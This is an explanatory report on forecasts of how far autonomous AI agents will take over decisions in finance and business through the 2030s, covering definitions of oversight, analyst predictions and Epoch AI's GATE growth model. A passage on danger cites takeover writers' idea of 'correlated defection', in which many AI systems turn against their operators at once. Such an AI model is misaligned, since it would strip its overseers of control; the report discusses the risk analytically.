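# Forecasts of autonomous AI agents in finance, infrastructure, government and business through the 2030s

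## What the forecasts count, and why delegation could be dangerous

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks and take actions, whereas a simple chatbot only gives answers. Analyst firms, economists and scenario writers have published forecasts of how much work and decision-making will pass to agents by 2030 and in the decade after. The forecasts differ widely, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast the technology will improve and how soon organisations will trust it, and partly because they count different things. One forecaster counts companies that have an agent, another counts decisions that no person approved, and either number can rise without the other.

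### Agents, delegation and the loan officer

The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the confusion back to the 1970s and notes that leading companies still stress different properties. OpenAI emphasises that the system works independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasises that the language model directs its own steps and use of tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent products, included only those that could run with little oversight, work towards a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of their own, and cope with vaguely worded instructions, and that had write access to a computer. Forecasters need criteria like these because vendors use the word loosely. The research firm Gartner (2025) estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies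 claiming to sell "agentic AI" actually sold it. It calls relabelling chatbots and older automation "agent washing".

A bank might use an AI agent to process 1,000 loan applications a day. For each one, the agent opens the file, requests a credit report, compares the stated income with the applicant's bank statements and writes up a decision with an interest rate. The bank then has to choose who, if anyone, reviews each decision.

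A bank may have a loan officer read an AI agent's write-up and approve each loan offer before it goes out. The officer is then "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. Or the agent may send the offers itself while an officer monitors it and can stop it or withdraw an offer before the money moves. The officer is then "on the loop", which *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, describes as a supervisory role without direct control in real time. Or the agent may send the offer and pay out the loan with nobody watching, and the bank learns of the agent's mistakes months later, when borrowers stop paying.

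Delegation means letting an AI system make and carry out a decision without a person approving it first. By this definition, a bank has delegated its lending if an officer only watches the system or if nobody does. A bank whose officer approves each loan has not, at least on paper. But an officer who has to clear 1,000 applications in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, and is arguably deciding very little. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer) and lists "meaningless approvals" among the open problems at the approver level. At the observer level, which would include the bank where nobody watches, the user can read the logs and use an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise step in.

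The phrase "human in the loop" is loose. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), applies it to any system that includes human feedback or intervention, so a bank that reviews fifty old loans a month to improve its agent could claim the label. Some firms doubt that the stricter arrangement will last. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that at meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, participants said that agents challenged the whole concept, and several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. In the loan example, the officer would then monitor the agent's decisions instead of approving each loan.

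In Britain, at least, firms remain legally responsible for decisions they delegate to AI. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, holds a firm and its senior managers responsible whether they built the AI system or bought it.

### Five things to count

The easiest thing to count is organisations that use agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results of *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026. Of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents. Each firm counts once, whether it has one agent that drafts memos or a thousand that move money. Such a count also can't show further growth once it includes nearly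 every firm. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. In it, 41% reported using agents, but 299 of the 300 banks already used AI of some kind in credit and risk decisions, so that second figure can hardly rise.

Counting agents in operation avoids the ceiling, but it doesn't measure how much those agents may do on their own. Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* reports that the Bank of England's chief technology officer put the Bank's total at 2,000 agents across 5,800 employees, with 5,000 agents expected. If the loan bank split its agent into four, one each for documents, credit checks, pricing and letters, its total would quadruple, but the same officer would still press the same button. Forecasts of how much business software will contain agents have the same weakness.

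The share of decisions taken without approval comes closer to measuring delegation itself, but it depends on what counts as one decision. Suppose 700 of the bank's 1,000 daily applications are for an average of £500 and the other 300 are for an average of £30,000. If the bank lets its agent settle only the small ones without approval, it has delegated 70% of its loan decisions but less than 4% of the money at stake. A forecast about "decisions" in general has this problem on a much larger scale, because it counts sorting an email and granting a mortgage as one decision each.

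Older software also makes the count harder to interpret, because a scoring formula can reject an applicant without human approval and still not be an agent. In the previous edition of the regulators' survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI. The most common type of model was gradient boosting, a statistical technique that turns a table of data into a score.

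Economic modellers usually estimate the share of tasks automated, meaning the fraction of economically useful tasks that AI systems can do in place of people, whether or not anyone delegates those tasks to them. To find out if loan assessment belongs in that share, a bank could give an agent 5,000 old applications and compare its choices with the loan officers' record. If the agent does as well, the task counts as automated, even if all the officers keep their jobs and still approve every loan. The consultancy McKinsey's estimate that agents could automate $2.9 trillion of US economic value by 2030 is a forecast of this type. Staufer and colleagues, who cite it, warn that such figures are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

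The remaining case is authority that an organisation cannot easily take back. Whether a person approves each decision does not show how easily the organisation could do so. A bank that lets its agent lend without review may still be able to switch it off and have loan officers doing the work the next day. Another bank may require an officer to approve every loan but be unable to replace the agent, because none of its staff can still assess an application unaided.

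The limited evidence available concerns the conditions for taking authority back. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied. Four had none despite running on their own, and some business platforms could only stop every agent at once. In the survey that IT-Online describes, 42% of banks lacked defined "kill switches" for AI models that cross preset limits. SAS and Microsoft, which produced the survey with the research firm FT Longitude, sell AI products to banks. Suppliers are another obstacle. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that firms rated many of their cloud suppliers both highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them. The FCA now expects firms to maintain fallback options and understand their reliance on any single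 model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

Suppose two banks buy the same loan agent. The cautious bank runs forty copies, has an officer approve every loan, and keeps enough trained officers to do all the work by hand. The committed bank runs four copies, lets them lend without human review, and has dismissed its officers and shut down the old system.

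| What a forecaster counts | Cautious bank | Committed bank |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using agents | One | One |
| Agents in operation | 40 | 4 |
| Loan decisions taken without approval | 0% | 100% |
| Loan assessment automatable | Yes | Yes |
| Authority the bank cannot readily take back | None | All of its lending |

The two would score the same in a survey of adoption, and the cautious bank would score ten times higher in a count of agents.

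British financial firms mostly resemble the cautious bank so far. DIGIT reports that only 2% of firms in the 2026 survey had agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% were using agents, or expected to within the next year, for tasks such as executing trades or approving customer outcomes. The 2% figure probably understates delegation, because about 46% of firms had agents that could execute actions within predefined rules, and any firm that lets them do so without sign-off has delegated at least a little. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

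The 2024 edition also had a figure of 2%, but that was the share of AI uses that involved fully autonomous decisions. In 2026 the regulators counted firms instead of uses, so the matching figures don't show whether delegation grew, shrank or stayed the same.

### Predictions, conditional forecasts, scenarios and targets

Even when two people count the same thing, their numbers for 2030 may be different kinds of claim. A prediction states what its author expects to happen. For example, Gartner predicts that agentic AI will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028. If the share turns out to be 3%, Gartner will have been wrong.

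A conditional forecast states what would follow if certain assumptions held, whether or not its author believes them. For example, an economist might assume that the error rate of AI lending agents halves every year and that banks delegate lending as soon as an agent outperforms their loan officers, then calculate that agents will handle most lending by 2031. If banks hold back for legal reasons, the second assumption is false, but the reasoning is still valid. A critic has to challenge the assumptions or find a mistake in the reasoning.

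A scenario is a story about how events could unfold, detailed enough for a reader to examine each step. For example, a bank might dismiss its loan officers and cut its costs, rivals might follow to match its rates, and by 2030 hardly anyone in the industry could assess a loan by hand. The detail makes a scenario useful for planning, but it also makes it seem more likely than it is. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance that all five happen is 33%. Some writers describe the course of events they think most probable, while others only want to illustrate a danger, so it helps to know the writer's aim.

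An official target is a statement of what a government or company intends. For example, a finance ministry might announce that agents will handle half of all small-business loans at state-owned banks by 2030. Officials can help meet such a target by spending money on it or by choosing what to count. They might count a loan as handled by an agent even if the agent only filled in the form.

These kinds of forecast often appear together. In a second press release, Gartner (2025) gave a prediction about business software in 2026 next to what it called a "best case scenario projection" for 2035, and a hurried reader could take both as what Gartner expects. Surveys of expectations can be misread in a different way. According to IT-Online, 76% of banks expect autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. That figure is a share of banks, not decisions. It also need not conflict with the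 British figure of 9%, since it concerns expectations for about five years ahead and the British figure concerns expectations for one year ahead.

### Why anyone asks about danger

If one bank's loan agent goes wrong, the bank can turn it off and lend more slowly for a while. The worry is that similar systems will come to run much of the economy, including critical sectors such as finance, power, telecoms and government, whose failure would quickly harm a whole society. These systems might then fail together, when the staff, suppliers and networks people would need to take back control are also gone or failing. Some of the conditions for this already exist. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued rely on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, which are therefore potential single points of failure. Using different models may not be enough. The *Artificial Intelligence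 Consortium minutes* (2026) record members of an advisory group to the Bank of England noting that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can produce correlated failures between firms even where the models differ. The Bank said in April 2026 that it would test for "herding" by trading agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In November it warned that autonomous systems could amplify volatility and liquidity pressures, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Writers on AI takeover fear something worse than these familiar financial problems. They describe correlated defection, in which many AI systems in separate posts turn against their operators' wishes at about the same time, and ask what level of delegation would make this irreversible.

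There are four main views on how far delegation will go, and how soon. Industry analysts expect most large organisations to have agents by 2030. Economists who base growth models on effective compute (physical computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) find that AI could do most tasks within two decades. Fast-timeline scenarios describe people handing over control within a few years. People who hold the slow-diffusion view expect that, once an AI system can do a job, organisations will take decades to let it do that job unsupervised.

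## Industry analysts: agents in most large organisations by 2030

Gartner, IDC and Forrester are research firms that advise companies on which technology to buy and suppliers on how to sell it. Gartner and IDC expect agents to be common in large organisations by 2030. Forrester, whose predictions mostly look one year ahead, is more sceptical about how much companies will gain from agents.

In late 2025 IDC forecast that 45% of organisations would be running agents at scale across their business functions by 2030. A year later, according to IT-Online's *AI-first business processes will dominate by 2029* (2026), IDC expected 60% of the Global 2000, roughly the world's 2,000 largest listed companies, to run most of their business processes "AI-first" by 2029, with agents handling operations and decisions. Gibson (2026), in *The five layers AI-first is rewriting*, puts the worldwide share in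 2026 at 13% and reports that IDC forecasts a rise from 9% to 50% in Asia/Pacific.

### Why the analysts expect agents to spread

Companies can get agents through software they already pay for. The supplier of their accounting or customer-service software may add an agent in the next update, and staff may start using it before any manager has decided to adopt AI. In IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025), the analyst Rick Villars calls this a critical early driver of adoption, and forecasts that agents will extend the capabilities of over 40% of enterprise applications by 2027. He adds that employees can increasingly build their own agents with tools that need little or no programming.

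Gartner predicts a similar progression in five stages. Suppliers first put assistants that depend on a user's instructions into most business applications by the end of 2025. Agents that can complete a specific task follow in 2026. By 2027 a third of agent projects combine several agents with different skills, and by 2028 agents work together across different applications. By 2029 at least half of knowledge workers learn to work with, govern or create agents.

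The second part of the case is falling cost. IDC expects the cost of an individual agent action to fall by 87% by 2029, even as the actions become more complex. It expects running the models to cost $68 billion a year worldwide by then, for 217 billion actions a day, or less than a tenth of a US cent per action. At that price, a bank could have an agent check every loan file twice at little expense.

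But the total bill can rise while the cost per action falls. IDC also expects 40 times as many agents in 2029 as in 2025. If each agent did as much work as before, at 13% of the 2025 cost per action, the bill would be about five times the 2025 total. IT-Online reports that 20% of enterprises have already seen their agent bills rise with no change in published prices, and that IDC expects this share to reach 55% by the end of 2027. Forrester predicts that marketing leaders at consumer businesses will have to scale back a third of their AI initiatives in 2027 because costs are rising as more suppliers charge for each use.

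Gartner (2026) expects agents to first disrupt work that needs many approvals and depends on timing. In the loan bank example, an agent might assess an application in a minute, but the file might then wait a day for an officer to approve it. Gartner expects companies to respond by giving agents "delegated authority" to act in their systems within set policies. Employees would move from in the loop to on the loop, becoming "agent stewards" who supervise outcomes. Gartner predicts that by 2028 over half of all enterprises will stop paying for AI that only assists.

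Gartner has also made more cautious statements. According to the Greek technology publication Infocom, its analyst Max Goss expects people to stay involved in agents' work over the next two years, mainly for security and governance reasons. He expects "semi-autonomous" agents to take on multi-step processes in particular areas, with slower progress in heavily regulated sectors such as finance and health.

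### What the firms predict

Gartner forecasts that agents will autonomously make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. Eight days before publishing that forecast, Gartner (2025) predicted that agents would augment or automate half of business decisions. The two forecasts are compatible because "augment" is a broad word. If a loan officer reads an agent's write-up and then decides, the decision counts towards the half but not the 15%.

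Gartner (2025) predicts that AI agents will resolve 80% of common customer-service issues without human intervention by 2029, and cut operating costs by 30%. These would be tasks like cancelling a membership, where mistakes are usually easy to correct.

Gartner's forecasts about software are harder to reconcile. In June 2025 it predicted that 33% of enterprise applications would include agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. Two months later it predicted that 40% would have task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. The second forecast is for a higher share, up to two years sooner. Gartner may have become much more optimistic, or it may have defined "agentic AI" more strictly than "task-specific agents", but it did not explain the difference in either press release.

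The June release also contains Gartner's most pessimistic forecast, that companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Agent use could still grow as Gartner forecasts, because a company that cancels four of ten new projects still has six more than it had before.

Forrester expects the disappointment to be more widespread. Forrester (2025) predicted that enterprises would delay a quarter of their planned 2026 AI spending until 2027, and reported that fewer than a third of decision-makers could link AI to their organisation's financial growth. Gibson (2026), in *In 2027, AI could account for 20% of all business tech spend*, reports on Forrester's predictions for 2027, published in October 2026. Forrester expects an unprecedented share of technology budgets to go to AI, and faulty AI-generated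 code to cause a global outage across several industries.

*Financial services in 2027* (Albertson, 2026) reports Forrester's prediction that a third of banks will announce an AI transformation programme and only 5% will succeed. It doesn't specify whether this means 5% of all banks or 5% of that third, which would be fewer than 2% of all banks. Forrester expects few to succeed because many will relabel existing projects while keeping their old processes. For instance, a bank could call itself "AI-native" and still send every loan through the same four departments.

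Forrester (2026) predicts that agents will influence 75% of purchase decisions between businesses, and Gartner (2025) predicts that agents will act as intermediaries in 90% of business-to-business buying by 2028, handling over $15 trillion. Neither figure measures how many of these decisions businesses will leave to agents. A purchasing manager who asks an agent to compare six suppliers and then chooses one herself has still made the decision, although the agent influenced it and arguably acted as an intermediary.

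IDC's predictions from late 2026 focus more on supervision. IDC expects 70% of Global 2000 companies to be able to verify their agents' decisions continuously by 2028, compared with 14% today, according to IT-Online. In one IDC survey, 95.4% of enterprises had deployed agents by July 2026, in an average of 11 live workflows. The 14% and 95.4% figures may describe different groups of companies, but if both are roughly right, most large companies already run agents whose decisions they can't continuously check. IDC expects the Global 2000 to shift 30% of entry-level and mid-level "execution" roles towards supervising agents by 2029. It also expects companies that can't shut down a misbehaving agent by 2028 to pay 25% more for liability insurance.

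### Counting the agents

IDC forecasts over 1 billion active agents worldwide by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. That implies there were about 25 million agents in 2025 and that the number grows about 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, there would be about 2.5 billion in 2030.

Gartner's figure for 2030 is four times as high. *These are Gartner's top strategic predictions* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Gartner expects people, companies and governments to have created more than 10 billion autonomous agents by the end of that year, in a prediction about the load on public services. Going from IDC's 1 billion to Gartner's 10 billion would require tenfold growth in about a year. Gartner also expects the number of agents in a large company to rise from about 15 in 2025 to as many as 150,000 by 2028, according to Infocom.

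| Year | IDC, worldwide | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 25 million (implied) | About 15 per large company |
| 2028 | 400 million (implied) | Up to 150,000 per large company |
| 2029 | Over 1 billion | No figure |
| 2030 | 2.5 billion (if growth continues) | Over 10 billion worldwide |

Gartner's and IDC's figures for 2025 are so far apart that the firms can hardly be counting the same thing. If each of the world's 2,000 largest companies had 15 agents, the total would be 30,000, about one in 800 of the agents that IDC's model implies. Smaller companies can't plausibly account for all the rest. By 2028 the gap almost closes, because 150,000 agents in each of those large companies would total 300 million, three quarters of IDC's implied world total. Gartner therefore forecasts ten-thousandfold growth in the number of agents in a large company over three years, while IDC's model implies sixteenfold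 growth in the world total. Some of that difference arises because 150,000 is the top of Gartner's range.

Different definitions probably explain much of the remaining gap. IDC counts agents inside applications, standalone agents from software and cloud suppliers, agents that employees configure themselves, and agents that companies build for their own use. Villars's article doesn't mention personal agents that people use at home, but Gartner's 10 billion includes agents that people create. Ten billion is more than one agent for every person on Earth, so personal agents could account for most of the gap in 2030.

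Gartner isn't consistent about how capable an agent must be either. In August 2025 it said that an assistant which depends on human input is not an agent, and its example of a real agent was a security system that scans network traffic and responds to threats. Yet Infocom's account of the 150,000 forecast describes agents that summarise documents for employees. If a document summariser counts, a company with 50,000 employees could reach 150,000 agents by giving each employee three, while delegating almost nothing to them.

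Counting actions is more informative than counting agents, though IDC's count of actions has problems too. IDC forecasts 217 billion actions a day by 1 billion agents, or 217 per agent. The loan agent takes about four actions per application, from opening the file to writing up a decision. At that rate, IDC's average agent would process about 54 applications a day. A bank with 1,000 applications a day would need 18 or 19 such agents, or one agent that handled them all.

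It is unclear what IDC means by an action. The firm expects agents to use 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls" a day, or about 17 per action. A token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word, and a call is a request from one piece of software to another. An action that took 17 calls would be a substantial piece of work, but 17 tokens would be about one short sentence, which is hard to reconcile with IDC's remark that actions will become more sophisticated.

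Even so, the forecast implies that most individual actions would go ahead without human approval. Approving every action that IDC expects in 2029 would take 217 million people working full time, even at the loan officer's hurried pace of 1,000 approvals a day, and companies won't employ that many. They might still delegate little if most of the actions are steps like opening a file and a person approves the decision at the end.

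### How analysts make these numbers

IDC divides its annual predictions into 25 research areas. In each area, a team of analysts draws on the firm's own research to pick ten developments and gives each a date and an expected business impact, so the 2026 set has 250 predictions. IDC's *The Great Rewrite*, a web page for the predictions' Singapore launch, lists what accompanies each one: the forces behind it, the decision it calls for, its effect on a company's technology, and recommendations. The list doesn't include a probability, a margin of error or a rule for deciding later whether the prediction came true.

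Analysts' predictions work best as planning assumptions. A technology director setting a budget for 2028 needs some figure for the number of agents, and a rough one from outside may be better than none. Gartner pairs its predictions with advice. For example, alongside a forecast about lawsuits over AI, it recommends setting aside money for damaging incidents.

The evidence for the predictions comes largely from surveys and clients. Forrester collects over 500,000 survey responses a year and has more than 1,900 clients. Its predictions about banks drew on data from 915 respondents in the United States, Britain and Canada. A survey like that can show what respondents are doing and planning, but not how many AI programmes will succeed next year, so the forecast that 5% will succeed must come from the analysts' judgement.

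Gartner's public account of the 15% forecast also doesn't explain how Gartner got from its evidence to that figure. The only survey in the press release is a poll of 3,412 people who attended a Gartner webinar in January 2025. Of these, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents, 42% had invested conservatively, 8% had not invested, and 31% were waiting or unsure. People who attend webinars by a technology research firm probably follow technology more closely than most, and the poll asked about investment, not decisions. Gartner refers its clients to a separate report for more detail. Infocom reports that Gartner based the 150,000 forecast on several surveys and on usage data, but doesn't identify them.

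IDC's forecast of a billion agents comes from a more formal method, a model that tracks adoption by type of agent and is meant to cover regions and sectors over five years. Villars gives the model's totals but not its equations, its starting data or the range of results under other assumptions. Outsiders can therefore check whether the totals are consistent with each other, as above, but can't tell which assumption affects the totals most.

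### How the predictions have turned out

Gartner forecast that 40% of enterprise applications would have task-specific agents by the end of 2026. Checking this would require a list of enterprise applications and a test for whether each one contains a real agent. Gartner's release includes an example of an agent but no list, and Gartner doesn't say there whether it weights applications by number of users. The release also uses both "forty percent" and "up to 40%", and an outcome of 10% would satisfy the second version.

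Surveys of companies can't settle the matter because they count companies, not applications. Counts based on suppliers' own descriptions would probably be too high because agent washing is common.

Gartner also predicted that "death by AI" legal claims would exceed 2,000 by the end of 2026, according to its summary of its October 2025 conference. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the threshold as 1,000, so a total of 1,500 would fulfil only that version of the forecast.

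IDC's surveys give very different adoption rates depending on the question, so its forecasting record is mixed. IDC's *FutureScape 2026* (2025) predicted that half of enterprises would be using agents by 2027 to redefine how people and machines work together. Its July 2026 figure of 95.4% suggests that adoption passed that level early. But at the end of 2025, IDC reported that only 40% of US enterprises and 27% of Chinese ones had agents in production. A survey of 1,146 business leaders, published alongside the 95.4% figure, found that 40% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees had deployed agents across several departments.

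In late 2024 IDC predicted that by 2026 companies would devote 90% of their uses of large language models to training smaller ones. That forecast looks clearly wrong. IDC now predicts that companies will move 60% of their AI work from proprietary large models to open-source ones by 2028, which suggests that companies still use the large models for much of their everyday work.

Forrester publishes reviews of its own predictions, including some that failed. In *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2024?*, it admits that "bold swings" sometimes miss. It counts its prediction that a major data provider would face legal action over privacy as a big hit, after two companies settled claims. *Revisiting Our 2025 Cloud Predictions* reports that Forrester's forecast of falling emissions at the largest cloud companies came true for Microsoft but not for Amazon or Google. These reviews are useful, but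 Forrester is judging its own predictions. The privacy prediction was also an easy one, since legal action against any of many companies at any time in the year would have fulfilled it. A forecast that agents will make 15% of decisions by a given date is much harder to get right, and success with predictions like the privacy one is little reason to trust it.

### Commercial interests

All three firms earn money from the market they forecast, and forecasts that make customers worry about falling behind can help suppliers sell to them. IDC says its Singapore event is aimed at "tech vendors building their go-to-market narratives" around its predictions, and lists sales leaders and marketers among the intended audience. IBM, which sells AI software, offers Forrester's AI forecasts for 2027 to people who fill in a form on its page *Predictions 2027* (2026).

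The firms present their work as independent research. Gartner claims "independence and objectivity" in its findings, and IDC calls its predictions evidence-backed, but Forrester states in a notice on the IBM page that its opinions reflect its judgement at the time and may change. The firms also have a reason to be accurate, because they sell advice to companies that buy technology, and a client that wastes millions by following a bad forecast may not renew its subscription.

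Analyst firms have also said that most agent vendors mislabel their products and that very few banks will succeed with AI. These claims count in the firms' favour, because a firm that only wanted to please suppliers would be unlikely to make them. But warnings can also sell research. Gartner's press release about cancelled projects refers its clients to a report called *Avoid Agentic AI Failure*.

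## Compute-based growth models: most tasks automatable within two decades

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has published the equations and default settings of its growth model, *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), so outsiders can check the arithmetic and try other assumptions. GATE simulates a world economy in which spending on AI makes AI more capable, more capable AI does more of the work, and the extra output pays for more AI. It calculates the share of tasks automated, whereas Gartner and IDC count agents or companies and publish few of the calculations behind their totals for 2030.

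GATE builds on Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from automating a few tasks to automating all of them. Both models assume that AI systems trained with more computing power can do more complex tasks. Davidson introduced the "FLOP gap", the difference between the computing power AI needs to start having a large economic effect (say, by doing 20% of tasks) and the amount it needs to do every task. The wider the gap, the more gradual the transition. Erdil and colleagues kept this idea and took several default values from Davidson's work. They say no earlier work had combined such a framework with a growth model in which investment responds to expected returns.

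### How spending becomes effective compute

GATE measures computing power, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. It multiplies compute by software efficiency to get effective compute. If a new algorithm can train the same AI system with half the calculations, software efficiency doubles, and so does the effective compute of every existing chip.

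The simulated economy can increase its effective compute by buying chips or by researching better chips or software. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praised the model for treating hardware and software research differently. A better chip design improves only new chips, while better software also improves the performance of existing ones.

For both kinds of research, GATE uses the same formula:

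growth rate of efficiency = θ × E^(−φ) × R^λ

E is the current efficiency of hardware or software, R is yearly research spending, and θ is a constant that makes the formula match recent growth. The exponent λ determines how much extra spending helps. At the default of 0.14, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%. The exponent φ determines how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as efficiency rises. At the paper's defaults, the same spending improves hardware 16% more slowly and software 52% more slowly after a tenfold rise in efficiency. Progress also slows as efficiency approaches a ceiling, which is 100,000 times the 2025 level for hardware and 10,000 times for software.

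At the start of a simulation, hardware efficiency doubles about every two and a half years and software efficiency about every 16 months, so a dollar buys about 2.2 times as much effective compute after one year.

Epoch AI's online documentation gives the ratio of λ to φ for software as 1.25, which implies a φ of about 0.11, but its paper gives φ as 0.32. With the lower value, a tenfold gain would slow software progress by 23% instead of 52%.

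Buying chips quickly is expensive in GATE, because chip factories take around two years to build. Suppose the economy wants to add new hardware equal to a fraction g of its existing stock within a year. As a multiple of that stock's normal price, the cost is:

cost = ((a × g + 1)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a)

The default values are 2 years for a and 4 for χ. Adding 10% to the stock therefore costs about a third more than the normal price of the chips, and adding 100% in a single year costs ten times the normal price. About 30% of the stock fails or becomes obsolete each year.

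### How compute becomes digital workers

Developers use compute first to train an AI system and then to run it (inference). A bank's loan agent, for example, depends on a model that a developer trained once at great expense, and it uses a small amount of compute for each application it assesses.

GATE arranges all economically useful tasks in a line from the easiest to automate to the hardest. How far along the line AI can get depends mainly on the largest training run. Running a system for longer, so that it can reason at length or try several answers, gets it further:

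capability = training compute × (inference multiplier)^(1/m)

By default, m is 2 and the multiplier can't exceed 100,000, so a system that runs for as long as is useful can perform as if it had been trained with 316 times as much compute.

The model starts with 10% of tasks automated. That share stays the same until capability reaches about 10^30.6 effective FLOP, then rises by about 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase until it reaches 100% at 10^36.5. In the model, the largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10^25 effective FLOP. Automating every task would take about 63 billion times as much, or 200 million times as much if the system also ran for as long as is useful.

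The figure of 10^36.5 comes from Ajeya Cotra, who in 2020 estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI by comparing it with the human brain and with evolution. Erdil and colleagues call the figure highly uncertain and let users choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41, a 100-million-fold range.

A simple extrapolation shows how much this matters for the 2030s. The GATE paper assumes that, on current trends, training compute grows by five orders of magnitude in a decade, or tenfold every two years. At that pace, with the model's other defaults unchanged, AI would reach the halfway mark and full automation in these years:

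| Compute needed to automate every task | AI can do half of all tasks | AI can do every task |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 FLOP | 2030 | 2034 |
| 10^36.5 FLOP (default) | 2035 | 2041 |
| 10^41 FLOP | 2041 | 2050 |

In an actual GATE simulation the dates would differ, because compute grows as fast as investment allows and not at a fixed pace.

Once AI can do a task, GATE calculates how many "digital workers" are available for it. A digital worker is the amount of AI that gets through as much of a task as one person:

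digital workers = compute available for the task ÷ compute that one digital worker needs

In the model, a digital worker needs 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest. At the start of 2025, 10^28 FLOP a year is available for running AI. That would be enough for 10 trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest, even if AI could already do it.

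Tasks just beyond the reach of training need even more compute to perform. If a task calls for 100 times the compute of the largest training run, each digital worker needs 10,000 times the usual compute to make up for it. A larger training run later removes that extra need, so a task can become possible years before it can be done with the usual amount of compute.

### Why growth comes late

GATE treats tasks as complements, meaning the economy needs some of each and can't easily replace one with another. For instance, a bank may need to assess the borrower and inspect the house before making a loan. If AI can assess any number of borrowers but only people can inspect houses, the number of inspectors limits the number of loans.

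The model combines the work done on all tasks into a single quantity, effective labour:

effective labour = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Tᵢ is the amount of work that people and digital workers do on task i, and the integral adds up all the tasks. The parameter ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one task can replace another. By default ρ is −0.65, so σ is about 0.61. The arithmetic is easier if σ is 0.5 and ρ is therefore −1. Effective labour is then 1 divided by the average of 1/Tᵢ.

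In an economy with ten equally important tasks and ten people working on each, the average of 1/Tᵢ is 1/10, so effective labour is 10. If AI supplies unlimited labour for five of the tasks, 1/Tᵢ falls to zero for those five. If the 50 displaced workers stay idle, the average falls to 1/20 and effective labour doubles to 20. If they move to the remaining five tasks, each of those has 20 workers and effective labour quadruples to 40.

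If AI takes over nine of the ten tasks and the displaced workers stay idle, effective labour rises to ten times its original level. If all 100 people work on the last task, it rises to 100 times the original level. In general, when AI has automated a share f of tasks, effective labour is multiplied by 1/(1 − f) if displaced workers stay idle and by 1/(1 − f)² if they move to the remaining tasks.

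| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers idle | Displaced workers moved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

Most of the gain in effective labour comes as automation nears completion. Suppose that automation advances by ten percentage points every two years and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Going from 0% to 10% increases effective labour by about 11% over the two years. Going from 80% to 90% doubles it over the same length of time, because the share of tasks that still depend on people halves and twice as many people can work on each.

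With GATE's default ρ, the increases are larger. If workers move, unlimited AI labour makes effective labour almost 6 times as high at 50% automation and about 345 times as high at 90%. These figures are upper limits, because digital workers in GATE use compute, which limits AI labour.

Output also depends on capital such as buildings and machines:

output = A × (effective labour)^0.65 × (capital)^0.35

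A is overall productivity, which GATE holds constant. If capital stays the same, quadrupling effective labour raises output about 2.5-fold, and a 100-fold increase in effective labour raises it about 20-fold. To get the full benefit, the economy must build more capital, which takes time.

Each year, an imaginary planner divides this economy's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research, and its compute between training and inference. The planner aims to maximise people's satisfaction from consumption over time, discounted by about 5% for each year of delay. A computer program finds the best plan by starting from a guess and repeatedly improving it.

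The planner also contributes to the delay by moving money from consumption and ordinary investment into chips and research years before AI can do most tasks. Much of the cost therefore comes before the benefits.

These are some of the main default settings, with the ranges that users can choose from:

| Setting | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| World output at the start | $110 trillion a year | $105 trillion to $115 trillion |
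| Human workers at the start | 3.6 billion | 3.4 billion to 3.8 billion |
| Investment in compute at the start | $200 billion a year | $50 billion to $800 billion |
| Tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Substitution parameter ρ | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |
| Exponent on capital | 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

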